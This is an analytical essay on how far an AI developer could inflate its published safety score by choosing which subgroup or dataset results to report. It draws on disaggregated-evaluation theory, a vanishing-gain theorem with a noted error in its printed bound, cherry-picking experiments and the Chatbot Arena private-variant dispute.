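# Can a developer raise its reported safety score by choosing which subgroup results to publish?

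## What it means to select subgroup scores

A safety evaluation of an AI model consists of test cases, usually prompts or simulated conversations, and a rule for grading the model's responses. The developer runs the model on every case and reports the percentage of responses that pass, so a higher score means a safer model. The results usually appear in a system card, a document the developer publishes with a new model. Regulators, customers and journalists use these results to judge how safe the model is.

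A developer can report the same results at different levels of detail. It can give one figure for all the test cases, or separate figures for English and Arabic, or for short exchanges and long ones. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) describes evaluations that assess and report a system's performance separately for different groups of people. People usually want such a breakdown because a good overall average can hide very poor performance for one group. But Barocas and colleagues point out that whoever designs the evaluation makes choices that influence the results. Those choices therefore also influence what readers conclude.

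After testing a model, a developer still chooses which subgroup scores to publish. Suppose it computes scores for fifty subgroups and publishes four. All four may be correct, but readers may still think too highly of the model, because the developer saw all fifty before choosing. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), an economics experiment, distinguishes this kind of selection from plain concealment. A sender with room to show all its evidence can mislead only by withholding some, which leaves a gap. Selection is harder to detect because the sender has more evidence than it has room for and can fill the space with its best items.

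A developer can publish a selection of results without meaning to mislead. For example, Anthropic (2026) publishes "select safety evaluation summaries" on its Transparency Hub, a website that condenses its system cards, and directs readers to the full cards for the rest. To work out how much a developer could raise an evaluator's assessment if it did select results to look safer, we need some definitions.

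### Attributes, cells and averages

An attribute is a yes-or-no property of a test case, such as "in English" or "single-turn". A single-turn case consists of one request and one response, while a multi-turn case consists of a longer conversation. A cell is the set of test cases that have the same value on every attribute, so n attributes give 2^n cells. For example, ten attributes give 1,024 cells.

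Real evaluations have many attributes. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the single-turn tests span 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran them in two settings: on the programming interface that other companies build on, with no added instructions, and on the consumer site claude.ai, with the company's standing instructions. It also ran multi-turn tests. A developer that tested every combination of policy area, language, setting and conversation length would have 448 cells. Restricting attributes to yes-or-no properties is only a convenience, because several can together represent an attribute with more values. Three, for example, give eight combinations, enough to label seven languages.

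To publish a subgroup score, the developer fixes the values of h attributes, called the disclosed attributes, and averages over the remaining m = n - h undisclosed attributes. If f(x) is the score in cell x, the subgroup average is (1/2^m) × Σ f(x), summed over the 2^m cells that match the disclosed values. For example, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to single-turn harmful requests 94.67% of the time on the programming interface and 99.53% on claude.ai. Here, conversation length and setting are disclosed, while language and policy area are undisclosed.

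The formula comes from *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024), which compares human evaluators with algorithms and was not written about AI safety scores. Each cell in the paper is a complete description of a person, such as a patient or a job applicant, and the score is whatever the evaluator wants to know about that person. The algebra carries over to safety scores, but a developer has more choice than a job applicant, who can choose which attributes to mention but has to report their own values. The developer can choose the value as well as the attribute, because it has results for English and for every other language.

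### Four cells and nine possible scores

The example below uses invented scores. Its test cases are sorted by two attributes, "in English" and "single-turn", and each of the four resulting cells holds a quarter of the cases.

| | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 92 | 95 |
| Other languages | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Average | 94 | 86 | 90 |

The overall average is 90, but the developer can truthfully publish a score of 95 for English cases, 94 for single-turn cases or 98 for English single-turn cases. Each average that the developer could publish is a candidate, and K is the number of candidates. The table has nine: the overall average, four averages that each disclose one attribute, and the four individual cells.

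Gaps between cells can be much wider than these. On the programming interface, Anthropic reports 99.30% for Fable 5.1 on single-turn requests about suicide and self-harm and 60% on multi-turn conversations about the same subject. Conversation length alone may not account for the difference, because the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of responses that were harmless, and the second is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, with a margin of error of 14 points either way. Anthropic grades each multi-turn conversation against a rubric specific to its risk area and warns readers not to compare those scores across categories. All four cells in the invented table use the same measure, which is often not the case in real reports.

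In the table, the best candidate beats the overall average by 8 points, but different results would give a different margin. The selection gain is the average of this margin over all possible results, or equivalently, the expected value of the best candidate minus the expected overall average. It is never negative because the overall average is itself a candidate.

The gain comes from choosing a cell after seeing the results, as a smaller case shows. With one attribute there are two cells, and suppose each is equally likely to score 80 or 100, independently of the other. The expected overall average is 90. The better cell scores 100 unless both score 80, which happens one time in four, so its expected score is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 80 = 95. The selection gain is 5 points, even though both cells have the same expected score. A developer that had to choose its cell before running the tests would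 expect a score of 90.

### Two readings of a published 95

Suppose the developer in the four-cell example publishes 95, the English score. For a company that plans to use the model only in English, this is an accurate estimate if its users resemble the test cases in other respects. If four in five of its conversations were multi-turn, the correct estimate would be 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 92 = 93.2. A regulator who takes the same 95 as the safety score for the whole system overestimates it by 5 points.

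The number is correct, and whether it misleads depends on what the reader wants to know. Labelling the figure "English" helps, but readers can still generalise beyond English. In Iakovlev and Liang's setting the problem hardly arises, because the evaluator wants to know about one person, who belongs to the group with the disclosed attributes. An evaluator of a whole AI system also wants to know about the cells outside the published group, and the selection gain measures an error only for this kind of evaluator.

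NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ meaningfully and require different calculations, so NIST wants evaluators to state which one they are measuring. The same practice would help with subgroup scores, where the tested group can differ even more from the population of interest.

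The confusion can also hurt the developer. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one set of safety tests uses deliberately difficult conversations, built around cases that the company's existing models did not yet handle ideally. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. A reader who took those scores as an estimate for ordinary use would think the model less safe than it is.

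### What "the number of breakdowns" can mean

The question of whether the gain disappears as the number of breakdowns grows is ambiguous. The "number of breakdowns" can mean how many attributes exist, how many of them define a published subgroup, or how many averages the developer publishes, and these can vary independently. The four-cell example has two attributes. A developer that publishes 95 for English and 94 for single-turn cases publishes two averages, each for a subgroup defined by one attribute. A developer that publishes only the 98 publishes one average, for a subgroup defined by both attributes.

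The differences become large with more attributes. When n = 10, a score that discloses two attributes averages over 2^8 = 256 cells, and the developer has 180 such scores to choose from (45 pairs of attributes, with four combinations of values for each pair). A score that discloses nine attributes averages over only two cells, and there are 5,120 such scores. If h has no limit, the developer can disclose each attribute as yes, disclose it as no or leave it undisclosed, which gives K = 3^10 = 59,049 candidates, and the developer may still print only one of them.

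Claims about growth must therefore specify what grows and what stays fixed. Iakovlev and Liang increase the number of attributes and let the evaluator see up to a constant fraction of them, so n and the limit on h rise together. Farina and colleagues varied other quantities, giving senders up to 50 pieces of evidence and letting them show at most one or at most three. A piece of evidence corresponds roughly to a candidate, and the cap on how many can be shown corresponds to the number of published averages. The match is loose because the pieces of evidence are independent once the underlying truth is fixed, while subgroup averages overlap. For example, the English average and the single-turn average both contain the English single-turn cell.

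If an evaluator forms an assessment by taking a weighted average of the published scores, the developer can do no better than to publish only the highest one. A weighted average can never exceed its largest component. Publishing both 95 and 94 produces an assessment between the two, below what the 95 would have achieved alone and further below the 98. This holds for every possible outcome of the tests, so it also holds in expectation. Iakovlev and Liang use the same maximum as an upper bound on what any choice of attributes can achieve, as long as the evaluator does not react to the choice itself.

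The ceiling applies only to averaging. Suppose an evaluator sees scores of 90 overall, 95 for English and 94 for single-turn cases. If the evaluator estimates the score for English single-turn cases by adding both margins to the overall score, the result is 90 + 5 + 4 = 99, which is higher than any score in the table.

### Who reads the scores

A naive evaluator treats a published average as if nobody had selected it. If the developer publishes the 95, this evaluator rates the safety of the whole system at 95.

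A sceptical evaluator also draws conclusions from the results a developer leaves unpublished. If the developer publishes a score of 95 for English and no scores for other languages, the evaluator suspects that the other scores were worse and lowers the safety assessment.

Real people seem to fall somewhere between the two. In a simple disclosure game in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what they had not seen. In Farina and Leccese's *Hiding a Flaw?* (2025), senders revealed or withheld numbers drawn from one to five. When a number was withheld, receivers guessed close to three, the average, which is what someone with no suspicion would guess. The receivers that Farina and colleagues studied became more sceptical as the sender's pool of evidence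 grew, but their guesses stayed too high. All of these subjects were guessing numbers in an experiment, so the results are weak evidence about a regulator or a professional auditor, who has more time and more at stake.

There are three main positions on how much a developer can gain. The first is that the gain vanishes as attributes multiply, even when the evaluator is naive. Iakovlev and Liang proved a version of this for exchangeable cells, meaning cells whose scores have the same joint distribution in any order. Independent, identically distributed scores are the simplest case. The second position is that the gain persists, or even grows, as attributes multiply. The third is that a sceptical evaluator removes the gain by assuming that unreported subgroups scored badly.

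## The case that the gain vanishes as attributes multiply

Iakovlev and Liang studied when people should prefer a human evaluator to an algorithm. The algorithm uses the same long list of attributes for everyone. A human uses fewer but can ask each person about different ones, as a doctor does when one answer prompts the next question.

In the model, the function f gives a person's type, such as health or ability, instead of a safety score. The evaluator sees some of the person's attributes and uses the subgroup average to estimate the type. A human evaluator can take in at most a fixed share α < 1 of the attributes.

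Iakovlev and Liang assume that the conversation brings out whichever attributes help the person most, instead of modelling how it unfolds. They call the improvement over saying nothing the value of context. The assumption deliberately favours the human. If even the best choice of attributes adds little, an ordinary conversation cannot add more.

For a particular f, the value of context can be large. Suppose a person's type is c if the first two attributes match and -c if they differ, and the evaluator already knows the first. A person whose attributes match can reveal the second and move the evaluation from 0 to c. But if the type depends only on the first attribute, revealing anything else changes nothing. Iakovlev and Liang therefore average the value of context over all the functions the person considers possible. Their main result is that this average, the expected value of context, shrinks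 to zero as n grows.

### From a person to a safety evaluation

There are two ways to apply this result to a developer's breakdowns. In the first, the person corresponds to a fixed deployment, such as a customer's English single-turn service. The developer can tell this customer about English results, single-turn results, both or neither, but French results would be irrelevant. Theorem 1, the main result, covers this case.

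In the second case, the developer reports to the public and can pick any subgroup. Corollary 1 fits this case because Iakovlev and Liang take its maximum over all possible people as well as over the attributes each could reveal. Every subgroup contains at least one person, so the maximum covers every subgroup the disclosure limit allows, at most 3^n of them. If the payoff is the evaluation itself, the quantity in Corollary 1 is the selection gain.

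The model suits developers better than patients in one respect, because a developer with all the results can look up the best subgroup. A patient rarely knows which facts would produce the most favourable diagnosis, so the maximum is only an upper limit on what a patient can achieve. The model fits developers less well in giving every cell equal weight, since a real test suite may contain far more English cases than Arabic ones.

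Both results concern a naive evaluator, although Iakovlev and Liang also extend them to one who reacts to the choice of what to disclose.

### The two assumptions

Assumption 1 is exchangeability. Before the tests, nobody has reason to expect one cell to score higher than another, or any two cells to be more alike than any other two. In Iakovlev and Liang's simplest example, every cell is either 0 or 1 and all patterns are equally likely, as if someone had tossed a fair coin for each cell.

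The assumption limits what the developer can expect before seeing the results, but it allows any results. English may turn out to explain every difference in the scores, as long as every other attribute was equally likely to do so beforehand, and each was as likely to raise scores as to lower them. The assumption fails if the developer already knows that its model is weaker in Arabic.

Each attribute added as n grows splits every cell in two. Assumption 2, which Iakovlev and Liang call constant unpredictability, requires the scores of the new, smaller cells to vary as much as those of the old ones did. Iakovlev and Liang defend this by pointing out that credit-scoring and healthcare algorithms use millions of attributes and still leave a great deal of uncertainty about each person.

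In the model, the English average is much more predictable when an evaluation has many attributes. Suppose cell scores are independent with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one attribute, the English average is a single cell, so its standard deviation is also 10. With ten attributes, it averages over 512 cells, and its standard deviation is 10/√512, or about 0.44 points.

Sorting the results of a finished evaluation by one more attribute cannot shrink the gain. The English average stays the same, and the developer keeps all the old candidates while adding new ones, so the best candidate can only improve or stay the same. The theorem compares different evaluations, some with few attributes and some with many, whose smallest cells are equally variable. It does not describe a developer dividing the same data into smaller and smaller groups.

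### What the theorem establishes

Under these two assumptions, Theorem 1 shows that, for every person, the expected value of context tends to zero as n tends to infinity. Corollary 1 shows the same for the maximum over all people, so even a developer free to choose any subgroup gains nothing in the limit. The proof requires α to be less than 1, because a developer that could disclose every attribute could publish a single cell, and single cells do not become less variable as n grows.

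The selection gain is never negative, so if the expected gain is small, a large gain is unlikely. For example, if the expected gain is 0.1 points, the chance of gaining 5 points or more is at most 2%.

Adding attributes has two opposite effects on the gain. It gives the developer more averages to choose from, which raises the expected maximum. It also makes each average cover more cells, which brings the averages closer to the same expected value. The second effect is larger, even though the number of averages grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The case of two attributes shows how the calculation works.

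### Two attributes, worked out

This example again uses the attributes "in English" and "single-turn". The four cell scores are now independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation s, and the developer may disclose at most one attribute.

Let U be the English average minus the overall average, and let W be the single-turn average minus the overall average. The average for other languages is then U below the overall average, and the multi-turn average is W below it. U and W are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation s/2.

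For a fixed deployment in English single-turn use, the developer has three candidates, with margins of 0, U and W over the overall average. The distance from the smallest to the largest of any three numbers is half the sum of their pairwise gaps. By symmetry, the expected maximum margin is half the expected distance, or a quarter of the expected sum of the gaps. The differences between the margins have standard deviations of s/2, s/2 and s/√2, which add up to 1.71s. The expected absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The selection gain is therefore ¼ × 0.80 × 1.71s = 0.34s.

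A developer free to choose any subgroup can also use the margins -U and -W, so it gains the larger of |U| and |W|, which equals (|U + W| + |U - W|)/2. Both U + W and U - W have standard deviation s/√2, so the expected absolute value of each is √(2/π) × s/√2 = s/√π. The expected gain is the average of these two equal values, which is s/√π, or about 0.56s.

If s is 10 points, the developer gains 3.4 points with a fixed deployment and 5.6 points with a free choice. In the previous section's invented table, the four cells have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, which would give an expected gain of 4.2 points. That is roughly in line with the table's actual gain of 5 points, the difference between the best average with one disclosed attribute (95 for English) and the overall average.

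### How the proof works

Iakovlev and Liang first prove the theorem for independent, identically distributed cells. The proof is difficult because the candidates overlap in complicated ways and average over different numbers of cells, so they replace the real candidates with simpler ones whose expected maximum is at least as high. If the simpler maximum shrinks to the expected score, so does the real one. The fixed deployment with two attributes shows how much each replacement raises the expected maximum.

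Making the candidates independent increases the gain, in the example from 0.34s to 0.54s. The English and single-turn averages share the English single-turn cell. When that cell scores well, both averages rise, but the developer can use only one of them. If each average instead had its own independent copy of the cell, every copy would have to stay below its own threshold for all the averages to stay below a given level. A single shared cell only has to stay below the lowest of those thresholds, which is more likely. A high maximum is therefore more likely with independent copies.

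**We can replace every average with one over the smallest number of cells.** An average over fewer cells has the same expected value but varies more, which raises the expected maximum of the candidates. In the example, the overall average covers four cells and the other two candidates cover two each. Replacing the overall average with an independent average of two cells raises the gain to 0.60s. In general, if the developer can disclose at most h attributes, every candidate becomes an average of 2^(n-h) cells.

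**This step replaces the averages with normal variables.** It changes nothing in the example, where the cells are already normal. Real safety scores are not normal, since they have to lie between 0 and 100. An average of many independent scores is close to normal, but small errors could build up in the maximum when the number of averages grows too. Iakovlev and Liang therefore use a result by Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato from *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012), which gives conditions under which the maximum behaves like a maximum of normal variables. The conditions allow far more candidates than there are cells in each average, because the number of cells only has to be large relative to roughly the seventh power of the logarithm of the number of candidates. That power grows like n^7, while the number of cells per average grows exponentially.

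The expected maximum of K normal variables with variance V exceeds their mean by at most √(2V ln K). Here K is 3 and V is s²/2, so the bound is 1.05s. This is about three times the true gain, but it is enough to show that the gain tends to zero.

To extend the argument above from independent cells to exchangeable ones, Iakovlev and Liang use de Finetti's theorem, a classic result in probability that applies under the two assumptions together. The theorem lets them treat the scores as if chance first picked a distribution and then drew every cell independently from it. A new training method, for instance, might raise the scores in all cells, but it would raise every candidate and the overall average equally, so it would not affect the gain. For each possible distribution, the gain tends to zero by that argument, so the average gain over all of them does too.

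The same reasoning applies to the lowest subgroup average. If the assumptions hold, a critic who searches for the worst subgroup also gains less from the search as attributes multiply.

### Why exponentially many choices are not enough

The bound √(2V log K) on the expected largest margin can be derived as follows. Let Z_1, ..., Z_K be the candidates' margins over their common expected value. For any positive number λ, the largest margin is at most (1/λ) log Σ exp(λZ_k), because the sum includes the term for the largest margin. If each margin is normal with variance at most V, the expected value of exp(λZ_k) is at most exp(λ²V/2). The expected maximum is therefore at most (log K)/λ + λV/2. This is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / V), where it equals √(2V log K).

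The derivation does not require the candidates to be independent or the same size, so it replaces the first two steps of the proof. It can also replace the third, because for independent scores between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound with V = 50²/2^(n-h), whatever the distribution of the scores. If the cells share a component, V should exclude it, since it cancels out of the gain.

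The theorem holds because the formula depends on K only through log K, which grows much more slowly than V shrinks. There are at most 3^n candidates, so log K is at most 1.1n, which grows linearly with the number of attributes. V is at most s²/2^((1-α)n), which shrinks exponentially for any fixed α below 1, so the product of log K and V tends to zero.

The developer has to square the number of candidates, K, to double log K. Averaging over twice as many cells cancels that increase, and each additional undisclosed attribute doubles the number of cells.

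### An error in the printed bound

The 2024 version of the paper contains a slip in the last step. Iakovlev and Liang take the variance of a single cell as 1 and correctly give their normal variables a variance of 1/2^(n-h). The bound on the maximum should multiply the standard deviation, 1/√(2^(n-h)), by a factor that depends on log K. They instead multiply the variance by that factor, in display (9) of the main text and in Appendix A.2.4, which gives 2√(log K)/2^(n-h). The mistake carries over into the proof of Corollary 1.

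A small example shows that the printed bound is too low. Suppose there are 20 attributes, a fixed deployment may disclose up to ten of them, and s is 10 points. There are 616,666 candidates, and the printed formula limits the gain to 0.07 points. But suppose the developer considers only two of them, one that discloses the first ten attributes and one that discloses the last ten. Each averages over 1,024 cells, and they share only one cell. The better of the two beats the expected score by 0.18 points on average, which is more than the printed limit for all 616,666. The corrected bound for the full set is 1.6 points.

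Theorem 1 and Corollary 1 still hold, because the standard deviation also tends to zero, but the convergence is slower. If the developer can disclose half of the attributes, the printed bound halves with roughly every two attributes added, while the corrected bound halves with about every four.

The slip weakens Theorem 2 more. This theorem compares a human who sees a well-chosen share α of the attributes with an algorithm that sees a larger share β, fixed in advance. Iakovlev and Liang conclude that people who want an accurate evaluation should prefer the algorithm once n is large enough. Their proof shows that the benefit of choosing the attributes shrinks faster than the benefit of seeing more of them. With the correct standard deviation, the proof works only if β is greater than (1 + α)/2. If the human sees 20% of the attributes, the algorithm has to see more than 60%, whereas the printed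 theorem requires only more than 20%. The paper's threshold of n ≥ 14 for Theorem 2 depends on the same faulty bound and needs recalculating.

The error appears to be uncorrected. In December 2025, the index EconPapers still listed June 2024 as the date of Iakovlev and Liang's latest revision.

### How many attributes it takes

The table below gives a range for the gain in an evaluation of realistic size, which a limit does not determine. It assumes that the developer can choose any subgroup defined by up to half of the attributes, and that the cells are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points.

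| Attributes | Cells in the smallest average | Candidates | Gain at least (points) | Gain at most (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 33 | 6.2 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 32 | 12,585 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 320 million | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 2.6 × 10^17 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The first row is the exact result from above. In the other rows, the upper figure is √(2V log K). The lower figure comes from dividing the attributes into two halves and considering only the subgroups that disclose every attribute in one half. Any two of these subgroups share at most one cell, so they are close to independent when there are many cells. A standard comparison result for normal variables then gives a lower bound on the expected maximum.

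The gain is higher with four attributes than with two, because the extra choice at first outweighs the extra averaging. It then falls, dropping below one point somewhere between 20 and 25 attributes, and with 40 it is too small to matter.

The 448 combinations of policy area, language, setting and conversation length in Anthropic's system card correspond to about nine yes-or-no attributes. With nine attributes, of which the developer can disclose up to four, the same calculation gives a gain of 3.5 to 7.1 points. So even if the theorem's assumptions held exactly, a developer with an evaluation of that size could gain several points by choosing which subgroup to publish.

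## The case that the gain persists or grows

The vanishing theorem covers only averages over large subgroups defined by attributes. If a developer can instead pick its results one by one, its gain does not shrink as the number of results grows.

Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, studied this kind of selective reporting by researchers who promote a new algorithm. In their model, a reporter tests the algorithm on N_A datasets and publishes the best N_P results. Each result is the improvement over an older algorithm, and the improvements are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation. Komiyama and Maehara ask what happens when the true mean improvement is zero, so that the new algorithm is no better than the old one.

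The model carries over to safety scores if each dataset is a cell and each improvement is the cell's margin over the expected score.

### Why a longer report does not solve the problem

Readers of such research look for a statistically significant result, meaning one that a worthless algorithm would produce with a probability of at most a, usually 5%. Theorem 1 covers a reporter who publishes a single result. Each of the N_A datasets has a probability a of giving a false significant result, so the probability that at least one does is 1 - (1 - a)^N_A. For a = 0.05, this is 64% with 20 datasets and over 99% with 100.

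Theorem 2 shows that making the reporter publish more results does not help if it still publishes less than half of them. Suppose it publishes the best quarter. With three results out of 12, their mean is on average 1.18 standard deviations above zero, and 0.95 is enough for significance. With 30 out of 120, the mean is about 1.26, and 0.30 is enough. The longer report is more misleading because the threshold for significance falls as more results are published, while the selected mean hardly changes.

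The proof applies only to large reports, with at least 384 published results if the reporter publishes a quarter of the total. But Komiyama and Maehara also simulated reporters who published the best third of their results, and false claims became more common as the reports grew longer.

When a developer publishes the best results from a large pool, the expected gain in standard deviations depends only on the share it publishes. If scores are normally distributed, publishing the top share q raises the expected mean by φ(z)/q standard deviations, where φ is the standard normal density and z is the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. The gain is 0.80 for the top half and 1.75 for the top tenth, whether the pool has a thousand results or a million. If subgroup scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a developer that publishes the average of its best tenth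 gains about 17.5 points.

The restriction to less than half comes from the proof method. A reporter who leaves out only the worst tenth of the results still raises the mean by 0.20 standard deviations, which is enough to produce a false significant result once the report contains about 70 datasets.

If the developer needs to publish only one result, the gain grows without limit as the number of results to choose from increases. On average, the best of 20 independent, normally distributed results is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above.

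### Free choice and choice by attribute

Both theorems are correct. Their results differ because they allow the developer different choices. Suppose an evaluation has M = 2^n cells, and the developer may publish the average of any half of them. The number of ways to choose half the cells, K, is nearly 2^M, so log K is about 0.69M. The variance of each average is V = 2s²/M, where s is the standard deviation of a single cell. In the bound √(2V log K), M cancels out, leaving about 1.7s. The true gain is 0.80s, so the bound is loose, but neither figure depends on M.

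Choosing by attribute allows far fewer options than choosing individual cells. With ten attributes, a developer that discloses one can choose among only 20 halves, such as all the English cells or all the multi-turn cells. The number of possible halves of the 1,024 cells has 307 digits.

The table below compares the two developers. Both publish an average over half the cells. The cell scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The gains from disclosing an attribute are smaller than in the previous section's table because the developer there could disclose up to half the attributes.

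| Attributes | Cells | Halves given by one attribute | Gain (points) | All possible halves | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.6 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.7 | 12,870 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 0.6 | 4.5 × 10^306 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 0.02 | about 10^315,650 | 8.0 |

With two attributes, the two developers gain almost the same. With 20, one gains practically nothing and the other gains 8 points.

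The same difference between the number of subgroups and the number of possible sets appears in research on detecting bias. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) measures how far two populations differ by finding the subgroup whose share differs most between them. With n binary attributes, there are at most 3^n subgroups, and the sample needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to n. Total variation, an older measure, is equivalent to a search over every possible set of cells, and it needs a sample that grows exponentially with n. The paper does not study selective publication, but in both problems the difficulty depends on the logarithm of the number of sets.

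A developer can choose cells almost freely without breaking any rule about attributes. Suppose it has 400 cells and publishes a table of 40 of them, each accurately labeled. A naive evaluator who averages the 40 rows is averaging whichever tenth of the cells the developer chose. The vanishing theorem does not apply, because each row is a single cell. If each row instead averages over many cells, the rows vary less, so the gain is smaller.

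The developer can also invent an attribute after seeing the results. It could label the cases its model failed as "ambiguous" and report only on the rest. If it can define attributes this way, any set of cells can become a subgroup.

### Experiments with chosen datasets

Several experiments use real results to measure how much selection can improve a reported outcome. The selection is among datasets, not subgroups of one evaluation, so these experiments are evidence about free choice of what to publish.

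Komiyama and Maehara compared two standard methods, logistic regression and gradient boosting trees, on 66 datasets where the task was to sort items into two categories. They scored each method by how much it improved on always guessing the more common category. Logistic regression scored 0.13 lower on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then published only the five datasets on which logistic regression compared best. A standard test on those five gave a p-value of about 0.0026, which would normally count as strong evidence that logistic regression was the better method. They report the same conclusion for any number of published datasets from five to ten.

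That p-value means the five results favoured logistic regression by about 1.25 standard deviations on average. The model predicts about 1.8 for two equally good methods. Logistic regression therefore had a real disadvantage, and selecting five datasets out of 66 was enough to overcome it.

In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) made a deliberately bad method look good by choosing which datasets to report. The archive contained 85 datasets for classifying time series, such as heartbeat recordings. They took a standard method that compares two series point by point and changed it to ignore the first quarter of every series. They then wrote a mock report on 20 datasets, where the changed method beat the original on all 20, reducing the error rate by 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points. On the full archive, it won by at least one point on only 19 datasets and lost or tied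 on the other 66. On one dataset left out of the mock report, accuracy fell by 23 points.

Even 20 wins out of 20 could be luck, because the 20 datasets were less than a quarter of the archive. By Theorem 2, a long report can mislead when the omitted share is that large.

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods by their percentage error on 13 datasets. For each method, they then searched for the selection of datasets that gave it the highest rank. With four datasets, which they describe as typical of published studies, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% could reach the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%.

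Some methods' ranks depended heavily on which datasets a report included. Informer, a deep learning method, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet could come first in a report on five of them. ETS, an older statistical method, had much steadier ranks.

According to Roque and colleagues, reporting six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. This agrees with Theorem 2, because their pool stayed at 13 datasets, so the published share rose from 23% to 46%. In Komiyama and Maehara's model, the same change lowers the expected published mean from 1.23 to 0.81 standard deviations. Requiring developers to publish a minimum number of results therefore protects readers only if the pool stays the same size. A developer that can add cells faster than it has to publish them keeps its gain. Requiring a minimum share would work better, but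 readers can check it only if they know how many results exist.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also select among versions of its model. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the site scores each model from the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many private variants of a model there and published only the best one's score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site, and the paper discloses this.

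Singh and colleagues simulated the practice by drawing the variants' true scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200. With ten variants, the best one scored about 100 points above the mean. An appendix to the revised paper gives a gain of 50 points with 20 variants. The two figures cannot come from the same simulation, because the expected maximum rises with the number of variants. The first implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27.

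LMArena, which operates the site, disputed this assumption in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and that the 100-point figure therefore had nothing to do with the site. It estimated the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

The two sides were partly describing different situations. If all the variants are identical, their scores differ only through chance in the voting, so the gain from choosing the best one disappears with more votes. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and Singh and colleagues put the gain from the best of 50 identical variants at 17.7 points. That figure is an upper limit from the formula √(2V log K), where V is the variance of a score and K is the number of variants. The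 exact expected gain is about 14 points.

If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain remains however many votes are collected. If the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula gives a remaining gain of 56 points, though the exact figure is about 45. The site's operators accept that such gains exist but consider them good, because the site has helped the developer find its best model.

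That defence is reasonable for model variants if the developer releases the variant whose score it publishes, because the public then uses the model that earned the score. With the same spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes for each variant, only about 9% of the expected gain would be error in the released model's score. The defence does not work for subgroup scores. Publishing an English score does not make the model safer in Arabic, and the developer cannot release only the model's English behaviour.

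Singh and colleagues also ran live tests in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The operators replied, correctly, that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. A developer that published only the higher of those two scores would still have gained 8.5 points over their average. One pair is too few to estimate the usual gain.

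The researchers wanted the site to publish the scores of all tested variants and to limit how many a developer could test. The operators instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after its release. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. If a model was first tested anonymously, the site labels its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes remove the part of the gain that came from noise, but the site still does not publish the scores of the rejected variants.

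### Choosing the groups and the measure

Research on fairness comes closer to subgroup scores, because it covers selection among groups of people within one evaluation. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes how a developer can make an unfair algorithm look fair by choosing which attributes to test, such as age or race, or by choosing how to measure fairness.

One simulation applied an algorithm with 75% accuracy to 100 people. Each person had 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes unrelated to the algorithm's accuracy. Some attributes still appeared to show a bias against one group, while others showed none, so a person could argue that the algorithm was biased or unbiased by choosing which attribute to report.

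In this simulation, the number of attributes grew while the data stayed the same. Each attribute split the 100 people into two groups of about 50, and the most favourable of the 2,000 groups would have an expected accuracy of about 90%, 15 points above the average. With enough random attributes, the algorithm would be right about everyone in at least one group. The vanishing theorem does not cover attributes added to a fixed set of data.

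Meding and Hagendorff then used a real medical survey with 134 yes-or-no attributes to train an algorithm that predicts how much medical care people will use. On one measure, the algorithm's treatment of racial groups appeared to differ by 12.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval that just excluded zero. After they widened the interval to allow for 134 comparisons, it ran from -33.4 to 9.3 points and no longer showed a clear difference. The correction works only if the reader knows how many attributes the developer examined. A developer can also use it to hide a real difference, since testing many irrelevant attributes widens the interval for all of them.

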